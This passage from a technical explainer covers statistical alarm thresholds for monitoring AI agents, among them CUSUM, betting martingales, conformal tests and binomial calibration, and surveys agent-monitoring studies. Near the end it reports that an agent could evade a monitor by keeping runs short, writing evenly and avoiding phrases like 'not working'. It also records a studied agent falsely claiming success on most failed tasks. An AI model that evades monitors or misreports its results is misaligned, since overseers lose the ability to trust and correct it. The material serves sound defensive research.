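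To handle bad behaviour whose exact form is unknown, Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky averaged the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic over a family of possible forms. They also found conditions that are easier to check for ergodic Markov processes, in which the next observation depends only on the current state and the influence of the starting point fades.

An agent monitor usually can't meet this theory's requirements. Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky assume that the benign distribution is known, which here means knowing the probability of each possible score after every possible history. Two long trajectories almost never share a history, so nobody can estimate these probabilities by counting. A stable long-run rate is also doubtful, because an agent moves from planning to editing to testing and may do all its damage in one short burst. The influence of past steps doesn't reliably fade either,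 since some actions, such as deleting a database, have lasting effects. Finally, the optimality results describe the limit of very rare errors and long delays, and many tasks end well before that limit is a good approximation.

The false alarm guarantee needs much weaker assumptions than the optimality results. It requires only a correct account of what a benign agent might do next, not a stable rate or a correct model of bad behaviour.

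### Evidence that is fair given the past

Ville's inequality holds however the steps depend on one another, provided each bet is fair given everything that has happened so far. It is not enough for a bet to be fair on average over all trajectories.

Suppose 2% of benign trajectories raise a flag at every step and the other 98% never do. Each step then has a 2% chance of a flag, so the ticket that pays 5 for a flag and 0.918 otherwise looks fair. But after three steps the gambler's average wealth is 0.02 × 125 + 0.98 × 0.77, or about 3.3, when it should be at most 1. A threshold of 1,000 should limit false alarms to 0.1%, but all of the trajectories in the 2% group eventually cross it and trigger false alarms.

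*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes this distinction for a test that certifies an agent as reliable. Its null hypothesis is that the next mission's chance of success, given all earlier missions, is at most some level, and the gambler bets on successes. A shared fault that makes many missions fail together lowers the chance of success and loses the gambler money, so the guarantee still holds. In an alarm, however, the gambler bets on flags. When one harmless error makes the next more likely, benign flags arrive in clusters and she wins money on them, which can make the alarm unreliable.

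The operator can fix the alarm by using an upper limit on the benign flag rate in each situation. Suppose the rate is at most 2% after a quiet step and at most 50% after a flagged one. The gambler can keep her old ticket after a quiet step. After a flagged step, she can switch to a ticket that pays 1.4 for another flag and 0.6 otherwise, which is fair at any benign rate up to 50%. Six flags in a row after a quiet step now multiply her stake by 5 × 1.4⁵, or about 27, compared with 15,625 under the old ticket.

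### Sets of allowed next steps

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general method. A robust stochastic model specifies, for every history, a set of allowed probability distributions for the next observation. A process is consistent with the model if its true next-step distribution is always in that set. Within the set, the distribution can change at each step and depend on anything in the process's past, so the method doesn't assume that the process is stable or that the influence of its past fades.

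A fair bet must pay back at most one unit on average under every distribution in the current set. To build one, the gambler guesses the true distribution of the process, finds the allowed distribution closest to that guess (in KL divergence), and uses the ratio of the guessed probability to the allowed one as the payoff. In the example above, if the gambler guesses 70% after a flagged step, the nearest allowed value is 50%, so the payoffs are 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the guess is an allowed distribution, the ratio is always 1 and the gambler risks nothing.

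Kurečka and colleagues prove that when linear limits such as "at most 50%" define the sets, for any monitor that keeps its false alarm rate at or below α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that never raises its alarm later than the original.

The running example is an agent moving left or right along a line of cells. The model allows a move to succeed with a probability between 65% and 85%. In reality a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. For an agent that always moves right, a ticket that pays 1.1 for a success and 0.4 for a slip is fair, since its average payoff under the model is at most 0.995. With the wind, the product of the payoffs reaches the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate after about 67 steps.

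How quickly the alarm comes depends heavily on what information the monitor uses. On a line of 13 cells, with an agent that chose left 90% of the time, a monitor that knew the true wind needed about 130 steps on average. One that learned the probabilities separately for each cell needed about 2,100, because it had to learn the same wind again in each cell. One that used the cells' coordinates could pool evidence across cells and needed about 350. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to bet on features that recur in many tasks, such as whether the last tool call failed.

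A monitor that scored each step only by how well it matched the model's prediction did not detect the wind when the agent moved left and right equally often. The wind made successes more common in one direction and less common in the other, and the two effects cancelled out. A single suspicion score can miss a real change in the same way.

The full experiments covered 925 test cases, made up of small grid worlds and standard software verification benchmarks with a finite set of states. In the 148 cases where the environment matched the model, every monitor's false alarm rate stayed below the permitted 5%. For an agent that writes free text, the operator would have to reduce each step to a short list of outcomes and then justify the limits for each situation. The guarantee fails if those limits are too narrow, but making them wide enough to be safe may also allow much of the misbehaviour.

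### Subtracting what was predictable

An older remedy is to predict each score from earlier ones and test only the prediction error. If scores follow the autoregressive model with ρ = 0.5, subtracting half of the previous score's deviation leaves independent noise, on which ordinary CUSUM works.

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, note that earlier case studies found control charts designed for independent data seriously misleading on autoregressive data. They also show that subtracting the predicted values solves this problem completely if only the constant term of the autoregressive model changes, because the likelihood ratio of the prediction errors is then identical to the one for independent data. This simplification fails if the correlation itself changes. An agent stuck in a loop might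 cause such a change, because its scores could keep the same average while each becomes nearly a copy of the last.

Dubey's CUSUM monitor used this remedy, scoring each step by a trained network's prediction error. It missed slow goal drift because the subtraction removes gradual changes along with the harmless dependence.

The predictor should also not keep learning from the trajectory it is checking. Han and colleagues introduced a lasting change into their data streams and ran the same e-detector on the errors of two forecasting models, one fixed and one that kept adapting. Within 960 steps, the detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs with the fixed model and in none of 45 with the adapting model, which had adapted to the change.

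### Tests of whether the order matters

Conformal test martingales offer a guarantee without requiring a model of the scores. They test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same observations is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a sequence with a trend is not.

The test converts each new score into a p-value, the fraction of the scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A gambler can then bet that the p-values will be unusually small. A bet that returns 1.5 − *p* times the stake is fair because *p* averages one half. By Ville's inequality, her chance of ever multiplying her initial stake by 100 is at most 1%.

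The null hypothesis is therefore that nothing about the scores changes over time, which is much narrower than benign behaviour. Suppose an agent spends 100 steps reading files, with scores around 0.05, and then starts editing them, with scores around 0.10. Both levels may be harmless, but each editing score ranks above all the reading scores. If the scores also creep upwards as the edits get larger, each p-value is about 0.005 and each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 1.495. Her wealth typically shrinks to about 0.01 during the 100 reading steps, but then passes 100 after about 23 editing steps. The alarm correctly detects that the scores are not exchangeable, but the agent is only making progress on its task.

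Overlapping observations alone can cause the same failure, even when nothing changes. Han and colleagues simulated a forecaster whose score at each step covered the next 96 values, so neighbouring scores shared 95 of them. They ran 60 simulations of 20,000 steps with a 5% limit on false alarms, which allows for 3 alarms on average. Alarms occurred in 2 or 3 runs when every score had fresh noise, and in 58 or 59 when neighbouring scores shared values. Using only every 96th score, so that none overlapped, restored the guarantee, provided the scoring rule stayed fixed. An operator whose monitor reads ten steps at a time could likewise count only every tenth score, although this can delay an alarm by up to nine steps.

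On real data streams, the same kind of martingale raised an alarm in all 180 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, it would have raised an alarm in at most 9 runs on average. Switching to a guarantee on average run length did not help. E-detectors that used the p-values from 405 saved runs raised alarms in every run at thresholds from 1,000 to 100,000, because the p-values were no longer valid.

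Another weakness comes from comparing every new score with one fixed reference set. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does this with 500 benign scores to monitor filters for harmful content. Each p-value is valid on average over possible reference sets, but if the 500 scores happen to be low, every later score ranks too high. The paper therefore calls its false alarm limits nominal and checks them by experiment.

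A conformal martingale can also miss a change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a change that leaves the p-values evenly spread, even though the test uses full knowledge of the pre-change distribution.

### What weighting adds

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) modifies the conformal martingale to tolerate a harmless change in the mix of inputs. Suppose an operator compares completed trajectories with a reference set that is 90% coding tasks and 10% web tasks, and web tasks later grow to half of all traffic. An ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm just because web tasks have higher scores. WATCH weights each reference score by its input type's current share of traffic divided by that type's share of the reference set. Coding trajectories get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and web trajectories 0.5/0.1 = 5, so each new score is ranked as if the reference set were half web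 tasks.

In practice the new mix of inputs is unknown, so WATCH trains a classifier to estimate the weights. A separate martingale monitors only the inputs, and WATCH begins weighting when this martingale detects a change. If both this martingale and the main one react strongly, the inputs have probably changed too much for weighting to correct. If only the main one reacts strongly, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

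On medical expenditure data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the mix of patients without making the model's predictions less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one adapted and did not. For harmful changes on the same data, the weighted martingale took 116 observations to raise an alarm and the ordinary one took 115. Both were more than three times as fast as a test with a comparable guarantee that tracked prediction errors directly.

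A later correction to the WATCH paper limits how far the method applies to agents. The original theorem claimed independent p-values under more general conditions, but Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with only three observations. The corrected theorem allows the next observation to depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Their experiments meet this condition because the observations are independent. Agent steps generally don't, since backing up a database before deleting it leads to a very different state from deleting it first. WATCH is therefore better suited to a stream of separate trajectories whose mix of tasks changes than to the steps within one trajectory.

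### Treating the trajectory as one observation

The operator can also avoid modelling the dependence between steps by reducing each trajectory to a single number, such as the highest value its running total reaches. A threshold set from the same number in past benign trajectories is valid however strongly the steps affect one another. Hard tasks, chains of errors and repeated counting raise the past numbers too, so the threshold already allows for them. Sadhuka and colleagues likewise model the whole sequence of scores together because the scores are not independent.

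This approach assumes that the new trajectory is comparable with the past ones in its tasks, agent and interventions. It also leaves less data, because 10,000 steps from 50 trajectories count as only 50 observations. Setting the threshold at the highest value seen in 50 benign trajectories gives an average false alarm rate of about 2%.

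## Setting the threshold from whole past trajectories

The 2% is an average over all possible calibration sets, and the rate for the operator's own set may be quite different. If the 50 trajectories in that set happen to be quiet, the threshold will be too low. The operator can limit this risk with a short calculation using the binomial distribution. The calculation works for any detector, whether a CUSUM, a betting game or the latest suspicion score on its own, because it uses the detector's output only as a number.

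### From past maxima to a threshold

Besides α, the limit on the false alarm rate, the operator chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set gives a threshold that breaks this limit. The procedure that Sadhuka and colleagues use then amounts to this:

1. Fix every detail of the detector, using other data.
2. Run it on *n* past benign trajectories and record the highest value it reaches on each.
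3. Sort these *n* maxima from highest to lowest.
4. Find the largest *r* such that, in *n* independent trials that each succeed with probability α, the chance of fewer than *r* successes is at most δ.
5. Set the threshold at the *r*th highest maximum, and raise an alarm when a new trajectory goes above it. If no *r* qualifies, never raise an alarm.

Suppose an operator has 100 benign trajectories and sets both α and δ to 5%. Let *q* be the level that exactly 5% of benign trajectories ever exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below *q*. The second-highest maximum falls below *q* only if at most one of the 100 trajectories exceeded *q*, which has a probability of 3.7%. The third-highest falls below *q* with a probability of 11.8%, which is above δ, so the operator has to use the second-highest.

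The bound requires the trajectories to be independent of one another and to come from the same source as future ones. Steps within a trajectory can depend on each other.

*Learn then Test* (2021) describes a more general procedure that gives nearly the same threshold. The operator lists candidate thresholds from highest to lowest and tests them in that order. Each binomial test checks whether the calibration set contains too few false alarms to be consistent with a false-alarm rate above α. The operator stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Testing many candidates requires no multiple-testing correction, because the procedure can choose a threshold whose true rate is above α only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which has probability at most δ. Any order fixed in advance is valid, so the same procedure can choose other settings, such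 as CUSUM's drift allowance.

Both procedures work poorly with detectors that produce only a few distinct values. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set thresholds for a 10% false alarm rate in 48 runs on agent benchmarks, and in 25 of them the monitor never raised an alarm on any test trajectory. The monitor sorts trajectories into a small number of risk states. In those 25 runs, so many successful trajectories had reached the riskiest state that every permissible threshold was at or above that state's score, which no trajectory could exceed. On the benchmark where the method worked best, one setting caught 83.7% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%. An earlier version of the code rounded the threshold slightly and so counted tied scores as alarms, which inflated both the false alarm rate and the share of failures caught in several runs.

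### How many trajectories it takes

The most cautious choice is to use the single highest maximum. It is too low only if all *n* benign trajectories stayed below *q*, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The operator needs this to be at most δ, so

*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With fewer trajectories, no threshold meets the guarantee. For small α the minimum is close to 3/α when δ is 0.05:

| False alarm limit | Minimum, δ = 0.05 | Minimum, δ = 0.01 | Minimum for a limit that holds only on average |
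|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 999 |

Increasing confidence by reducing δ from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more trajectories, but lowering the false alarm limit can take far more. An operator who wants at most one false alarm per thousand benign trajectories needs about three thousand benign trajectories, each with an outcome that someone has checked.

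The last column is for conformal risk control, one of the two methods that Schirmer and colleagues tested. It limits only the average risk over possible calibration sets. To get both the average guarantee and the high-confidence one, Sadhuka and colleagues used nine tenths of the target for α and the remaining tenth for δ, which raises the minimum for a 5% target to 116.

Meeting the minimum makes a threshold possible but not efficient. With 59 trajectories and a 5% limit, the threshold is the highest maximum, and the actual false alarm rate averages only 1.7%. The operator is using a third of the permitted false alarms and missing bad trajectories that a lower threshold would catch. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied an equivalent bound with δ = 0.05 to four benchmarks with different amounts of benign calibration data:

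| Independent benign cases | Threshold for a 5% limit | Threshold for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | None | None |
| 69 | Highest | 3rd highest |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 5th highest |
| 372 | 12th highest | 28th highest |

With 372 cases and a 5% limit, the actual rate averages 3.2%. In the benchmark with 23 cases, which consists of web tasks, several trajectories share one task template, so Gao counted templates as the independent cases. That left too few to set any threshold. The monitor had no false alarms only because it never raised an alarm, so Gao recorded the result as an abstention.

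### Learning the likelihood ratio from past scores

The binomial bound leaves the choice of detector open. Sadhuka and colleagues use a likelihood ratio, as the SPRT does, but learn it from trajectories labelled as successes or failures. For each step *t*, they fit a simple classifier (logistic regression) that takes all the scores up to that step and estimates the probability *g* that the trajectory will succeed. If a fraction π of past trajectories succeeded, Bayes' rule converts the estimate into a likelihood ratio of failure to success:

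((1 − *g*)/*g*) × (π/(1 − π)).

If 60% of past trajectories succeeded and the classifier gives the current one a 20% chance of success, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The classifier takes the whole sequence of scores as input, so it can learn that ten high scores in a row often stem from a single odd event. Half of the labelled trajectories are used to fit the classifiers and the other half to set the threshold.

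The experiments covered six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. Two tool-using agents, Aviary and OctoTools, worked on three of the sets, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimated their chance of success after each tool call. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through the other three, and a process reward model, which is trained to judge individual reasoning steps, supplied the scores. All of these scores were weak evidence of success, with an AUROC (the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a better score than a randomly chosen failure) between 0.59 and 0.70.

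On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, four rules with a 40% limit on false alarms gave these results:

| Rule | False alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability, used directly as the threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Learned ratio, threshold from past maxima | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's probability, threshold from past maxima | 12% | 36% |

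Among the rules that stayed within the limit, the learned ratio caught more than twice as many failures as the verifier's probability. Ties in the verifier's probabilities may explain part of the gap. Its false alarm rate could have been as high as 36%, but a language model asked for a probability tends to repeat a few round numbers, and the next threshold down may have flagged too many successes. A 40% limit is far too loose for halting an agent, though an operator might accept it for triggering a second check that uses few resources.

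The first rule can miss its target false alarm rate even when the verifier's probabilities are accurate. In an example from Sadhuka and colleagues, a verifier correctly gives 99% of trajectories a 0.5% chance of success and the remaining 1% a 50% chance. An operator who wants a 1% false alarm rate might raise an alarm whenever the estimated chance of success is below 1%. About 1% of all trajectories succeed, and half of those successes come from the low-scoring group, so the rule flags about half of all successful trajectories instead of the intended 1%.

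### Why Ville's threshold failed

Ville's inequality gives a threshold of 1/α without a calibration set, but it requires an e-process. An exact likelihood ratio is an e-process, but an estimated one usually isn't, because its average under benign behaviour can exceed one.

A small error in the estimated flag rate can grow quickly over a long trajectory. Suppose the monitor from earlier flags 2% of benign steps and 10% of bad ones, but the operator saw three flags in 200 benign steps and estimated the benign rate at 1.5%. A flag then multiplies the ratio by 6.67, and a step without a flag multiplies it by 0.914. On a benign step, the average multiplier is 1.029 instead of 1. After 200 benign steps, the average ratio is about 290, so the inequality no longer limits false alarms.

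Sadhuka and colleagues tested a randomised version of Ville's threshold that lowers the threshold at the final step to recover some power. With learned ratios, it kept false alarms within the limit on only two of the six datasets. Schirmer and colleagues found that the ordinary version also exceeded false alarm limits of 5% and 10% on mathematics problems solved by the small model Mistral-7B.

A threshold from past maxima avoids the problem because any error in the learned ratio affects both the past benign trajectories and the new ones. An inflated ratio raises the past maxima, which raises the threshold. A poor estimate therefore reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid. With only 100 labelled trajectories from the MATH dataset, Sadhuka and colleagues saw more variation between random splits of the data, but the average false alarm rate stayed within the limit.

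### One threshold on the latest score

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether an operator needs the learned ratio. Their rule raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score crosses a fixed threshold set from past trajectories. They compared it with the learned ratio on MATH problems attempted by Claude Haiku 4.5, which gets 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which gets 26% right. The version of their rule with a high-confidence guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as the learned ratio with a calibrated threshold. Its alarms came about halfway through the solution, well before those of the learned ratio.

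This differs from the bell-curve example, where adding up ten scores caught 94% of bad trajectories and the highest score caught only 45%, but the scores in that example were independent and each reflected one step. Schirmer and colleagues' verifiers reread everything so far at each step, so the latest score already reflects most of the earlier evidence. The timing comparison is also less clear than it looks, because they averaged the delay over correct alarms only. A rule that catches extra, harder cases late therefore appears slower even if it is just as fast on the easy ones.

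The learned ratio still does better by a wide margin on HotpotQA, so which rule works better probably depends on the verifier. The MATH verifier was a model trained to judge mathematical steps, while the HotpotQA verifier was a general model that wrote down a probability. An operator can try both rules on the same labelled trajectories, as long as they keep a separate set for choosing the final threshold.

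The quality of the verifier mattered more than the rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the trained verifier with Mistral-7B's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no computation, power at a 30% false alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. In tests on harmful text, power was close to 100% with a verifier trained on the same dataset, but with Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, it stayed below 80% on conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers.

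They also applied the method in reverse, to limit missed detections. The operator collects past bad trajectories and sets the threshold so that nearly all of them raise an alarm. The same minimum sample sizes apply, so a 5% limit on misses with δ = 0.05 requires at least 59 bad trajectories. The false alarm rate then depends on the verifier's quality, and it was high when the limit on misses was strict. Like any estimate from past failures, this guarantee on power covers only future failures that resemble the past ones, and an operator may have no examples of the behaviour that matters most.

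### A certified alarm for a computer-use agent

Most of these trajectories were short. On HotpotQA, the learned ratio took 3.2 steps on average to detect a failure at the 40% setting. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) studied longer runs in *CURA*. Their agent operates a desktop computer using screenshots, mouse and keyboard, for up to 100 steps per task. It completed 290 of 361 OSWorld benchmark tasks. In 64 of its 71 failures it ended by claiming success, and it never used the command for reporting failure.

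The monitor reads only what is visible from outside the model and makes no language model calls. At each step it combines six measurements:

- how often the agent's recent reasoning contains phrases such as "not working" or "going in circles"
- how unusual the step's duration, length and effect on the screen are for that type of action
- how far the next screen differs from what a predictor trained on successful runs expects
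- how many tokens the agent wrote
- how widely its visits are spread over different screens
- how new the current screen is

The monitor standardises these, adds them up with signs fixed in advance, and feeds the sum into a CUSUM with a drift allowance of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues then chose the threshold by the *Learn then Test* procedure, with δ = 0.05 and successful runs only:

| False alarm limit | CUSUM threshold | Actual false alarm rate | Failures detected | Median steps left at the alarm |
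|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.70 | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 16.97 | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 5.47 | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The 31-step warning applies only to the failures that the monitor caught, which were mostly long. Half of all failed runs ended within 23 steps. The study also had too few successful runs to certify a 1% false alarm rate, which requires 299 in the calibration set. It had only 290 in total.

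The false alarm rates in the table come from the same runs used to set the thresholds. To check them on held-out runs, Kumar and colleagues split the successful runs into three parts 200 times, fitted the monitor on one part, set the threshold on another and counted false alarms on the last. The false alarm rate exceeded its limit in 2.0%, 4.5% and 6.5% of the splits for the three settings, close to the permitted 5%. The share of failures detected fell slightly, to 24%, 41% and 56%.

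A much simpler monitor did nearly as well. Failed runs tend to be long, so the total number of tokens an agent writes is a good predictor of failure. Measured after the run ended, this count had an AUROC of 0.802, against 0.828 for the best combination of signals, a difference small enough to be chance. During a run, a CUSUM on tokens alone caught 34% of failures at the 10% setting, and so did a rule that always raises an alarm at step 40. The full monitor caught 42%, which is six more failures out of 71. Its lead was wider at the 20% setting, where it caught 56% on new runs, against 38% for the token CUSUM and 47% for the step-40 rule. At the 5% setting, it had no clear advantage over the token CUSUM.

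### Using the alarm to rescue failing runs

To test whether the alarms were useful, Kumar and colleagues then reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks and called in a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, whenever the CUSUM crossed its 20% threshold. The stronger model read the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen. It could then send the agent a short correction or make it plan again, at most twice per task. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 reruns, and 23 of the 70 succeeded.

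For comparison, they reran the failures with the stronger model planning from the start. This also rescued 23 tasks, 17 of them the same ones, but it used the stronger model on every task. Calling the stronger model only after an alarm therefore rescued as many tasks while using that model in about half as many runs.

The result is less certain than the matching totals suggest. An agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without help, and Kumar and colleagues consider thirteen of the changed outcomes under each approach consistent with such luck. The two approaches also differed in how the stronger model intervened, and no experiment tested intervention at random moments. The stronger model might have rescued as many tasks by stepping in halfway through 38 randomly chosen runs.

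The same threshold also raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 successful runs. When Kumar and colleagues reran those tasks with the stronger model available, 38 succeeded again and eight failed. Over the whole benchmark, completed tasks still rose from 290 to 305. At a threshold tuned to a 10% false alarm rate, halting flagged runs instead of escalating them saved 28% of the tokens but lowered the share of completed tasks from 80% to 72%.

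The monitor misses failures that don't show up in the behaviour it measures. It caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks that involve several applications, where a struggling agent tends to repeat the same steps. It caught two of nine in the web browser and none of five in the media player and word processor. In most of the missed failures, the run was short, nothing looked odd, and the agent confidently reported success. In one document-editing task, the agent faithfully followed a plan based on wrong assumptions about formatting and scored 0.29. With a correct plan, the same agent scored 0.99, but no measurement of its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

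### Evidence that is sparse and late

In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied where the evidence of failure appears in failed trajectories from five datasets: customer support chats, appointment bookings, conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, and two agent benchmarks, AppWorld and ALFWorld. Three language models read each complete trajectory and rated every turn from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the failure. Only 4.7% to 11.3% of turns had an average rating of at least 4, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through the trajectory.

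In the two agent benchmarks, about a tenth of the turns were highly relevant, and the first of these came roughly two thirds of the way through the run. A failed run of 50 steps would therefore have about five highly relevant steps, starting around step 33. That leaves little time for a detector that accumulates evidence slowly. Dubey found the same problem with failures that end within three steps of their onset.

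The judges knew the outcome when they rated each turn, so the figures reflect hindsight. Some turns may contain useful early warnings that raters would not call highly relevant afterwards. Human annotators who checked 50 trajectories also found that highly relevant turns were few and came late, and their ratings correlated moderately to strongly with the models' (0.49 to 0.74).

This pattern is a problem for monitors trained on outcomes, because the usual method labels every step of a failed trajectory as failing, including the many steps before anything goes wrong. Baidya and colleagues instead trained a network, using only the final label, to estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome. They then combined the largest contributions so far with an ordinary prediction. With a simple threshold on the result, the best accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.8% on AppWorld and from 69.5% to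 81.3% on the customer support chats. On a measure that rewards alerts for being both accurate and early, the new predictor scored 1% to 10% better than the ordinary one.

They also trained a separate policy to decide when to raise the alarm, with a parameter that the operator can adjust to favour earlier or more accurate alerts. With the same predictor, this policy beat two existing stopping methods by 3% to 42% or more on the combined measure. The whole monitor cost between 1,103 and 3,749 times less per decision than asking GPT-5.2 for a probability of failure. The parameter does not set a false alarm rate, so an operator who wants a guarantee on that rate would have to run each setting on past benign trajectories and count the alarms, as with any other detector.

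### A good ranking with no useful threshold

Many of these studies report AUROC, which can be high even when a monitor is useless in practice. If 8% of benign trajectories score higher than every bad one, and the rest score lower than every bad one, the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold with a 5% false alarm rate is higher than every bad trajectory's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

Gao found a similar case. The agent, built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, worked through tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing planted instructions. The monitor was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numerical activity inside the model. It had to predict, just after the agent received the planted text, whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. One version of the probe, which averaged the activity over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92,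 but it caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and only four at the 10% setting.

Two other monitors had the opposite problem at the 10% setting. The one that used the activity at the last word of the request raised false alarms on 18.7% of the 75 benign cases, and the one that combined this activity with the visible text raised them on 20.0%. Gao had set the thresholds correctly from 100 past cases. If the new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate as high as 18.7% would have been about 0.2%. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, and the scores of benign cases had evidently shifted between them.

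These figures are counted per case, and the agent attempted each case ten times. An alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm, and an alarm on any harmful attempt counted as a detection, so a single case could count towards both. An operator whose agent runs each task once should expect different rates. Gao also planned for at least 40 bad cases but got 38, and therefore treats the evidence as insufficient to approve any of the monitors.

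Probes did better on two simpler problems. Combined with information from the text, and with the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, they detected 64% of high-stakes inputs (AUROC 0.957) and 72% of upcoming refusals (AUROC 0.935). On the refusal data, Gao also trained a version that concentrated on false alarm rates below 10%. This lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the share of refusals caught at the 10% setting from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt aimed at the 5% setting made detection worse, so the method does not always help. An operator choosing between monitors should compare how many bad trajectories each catches at the intended false alarm rate, and can ignore the AUROC.

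### When conditions change

The binomial bound applies to new trajectories from the same source as the calibration set. In most of these experiments, the researchers guaranteed this by splitting one collection of runs at random. Sadhuka and colleagues repeated the split 50 times, and Kumar and colleagues 200 times. These repeated splits confirm the arithmetic but provide little evidence about whether the bound will hold on future tasks.

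The exceptions, including Gao's new user tasks, are discouraging. When Kumar and colleagues tried their monitor on the same agent with a stronger model doing the planning, the false alarm rate tripled and the AUROC fell to 0.717. They recommend recalibrating after every such change, which takes a fresh set of successful runs. Thresholds may transfer better for robots. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets its alarm by how far a robot's failure score rises above the typical score for that moment in a successful run. The scores of successful runs looked similar on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, so the thresholds seemed to transfer, although the formal guarantee holds only approximately for the unfamiliar ones.

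Each recalibration also risks setting the threshold too low, with a probability of up to 5% when δ = 0.05. An operator who recalibrates every week could have such a threshold in two or three weeks of the year.

### Failed tasks and harmful ones

Sadhuka, Kumar, Baidya and their colleagues measured whether agents or conversations failed at their tasks. Few people would halt an agent over a wrong answer or an unsaved document. Only two of the studies looked at anything closer to harm. Schirmer and colleagues used conversations in which people tried to draw harmful answers from a chatbot, and Gao used agents that followed planted instructions. None of these studies included an agent that tried to avoid detection.

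Task success does not show that a run was benign, because an agent can complete its task and also copy a customer database to an outside server. If such a run enters the calibration set and the monitor gives it a high score, it raises the threshold. With 59 trajectories, a 5% limit and δ = 0.05, the threshold is the highest of the trajectories' maximum scores, so a single harmful run labelled as benign can set it. The false alarm guarantee still holds, but the monitor will not flag similar runs. Someone therefore has to read the highest-scoring calibration trajectories before accepting the threshold.

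Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could easily evade their monitor by keeping its runs short, writing at an even pace and avoiding phrases such as "not working". The monitor would then no longer achieve its 42% detection rate, though the false alarm guarantee would still hold because it depends only on successful runs. They also advise against training an agent on its own monitor's score, since the agent may learn to hide the signs of trouble instead of avoiding the trouble.

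Once a monitor is in use, its alarms distort the next calibration set. If the operator halts every flagged run, nobody learns which of those runs would have succeeded. The known successes all stayed below the old threshold, so a new threshold based on them will be lower, and the one after that lower again. The operator can prevent this by letting a random sample of flagged runs continue under close supervision and giving their outcomes extra weight in the calibration set.

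## Choosing between a closer look and a halt

A calibrated threshold limits how often benign trajectories raise an alarm, but the operator must still decide whether an alarm should bring in a reviewer or end the run. The choice depends on the downsides of each response and how much harm it would prevent.

Suppose a response costs *c* whether or not the agent is misbehaving, and prevents a loss *L* if it is. If the probability of misbehaviour is *p*, the response saves *pL* on average, so it is worth taking when

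*p* > *c*/*L*.

Let one trajectory in 10,000 be bad, and let the preventable loss be $40,000. A $20 review is worth its cost once *p* exceeds 20/40,000, or 0.05%, and a $500 halt once *p* exceeds 1.25%. By Bayes' rule, the odds of misbehaviour are the prior odds (1 to 9,999) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the record so far, which gives the ratio each response needs:

| Response | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed | Logarithm | Benign trajectories that ever reach it |
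|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 review | 0.05% | 5 | 1.61 | at most 20% |
| $500 halt | 1.25% | 127 | 4.84 | at most 0.8% |

The last column follows from Ville's inequality. With the monitor that flags 2% of benign steps and 10% of bad ones, one flag at the first step is almost exactly enough to trigger a review, and four in a row are enough to trigger a halt.

The inequality also caps the cost of false alarms. Reviewing 20% of benign trajectories at $20 each costs an average of $4 per trajectory, and halting 0.8% of them at $500 each costs about the same. Without monitoring, the average loss from harm is also $4 per trajectory ($40,000 divided by 10,000). These figures match because the evidence required rises in proportion to the cost of the response. An operator who follows the rule therefore never spends much more, on average, on either kind of false alarm than the harm would have cost without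 monitoring.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares each response with doing nothing, but a halt should also be compared with a review. Suppose a review never mistakes a benign agent for a bad one and catches a bad one in time 80% of the time, after which the operator halts it. Halting immediately then has a lower expected loss than reviewing first only if *p* is above 5.7%. Reaching that level takes a likelihood ratio of about 606, compared with 127 when the alternative to halting is doing nothing. The required ratio rises as the review gets better and faster.

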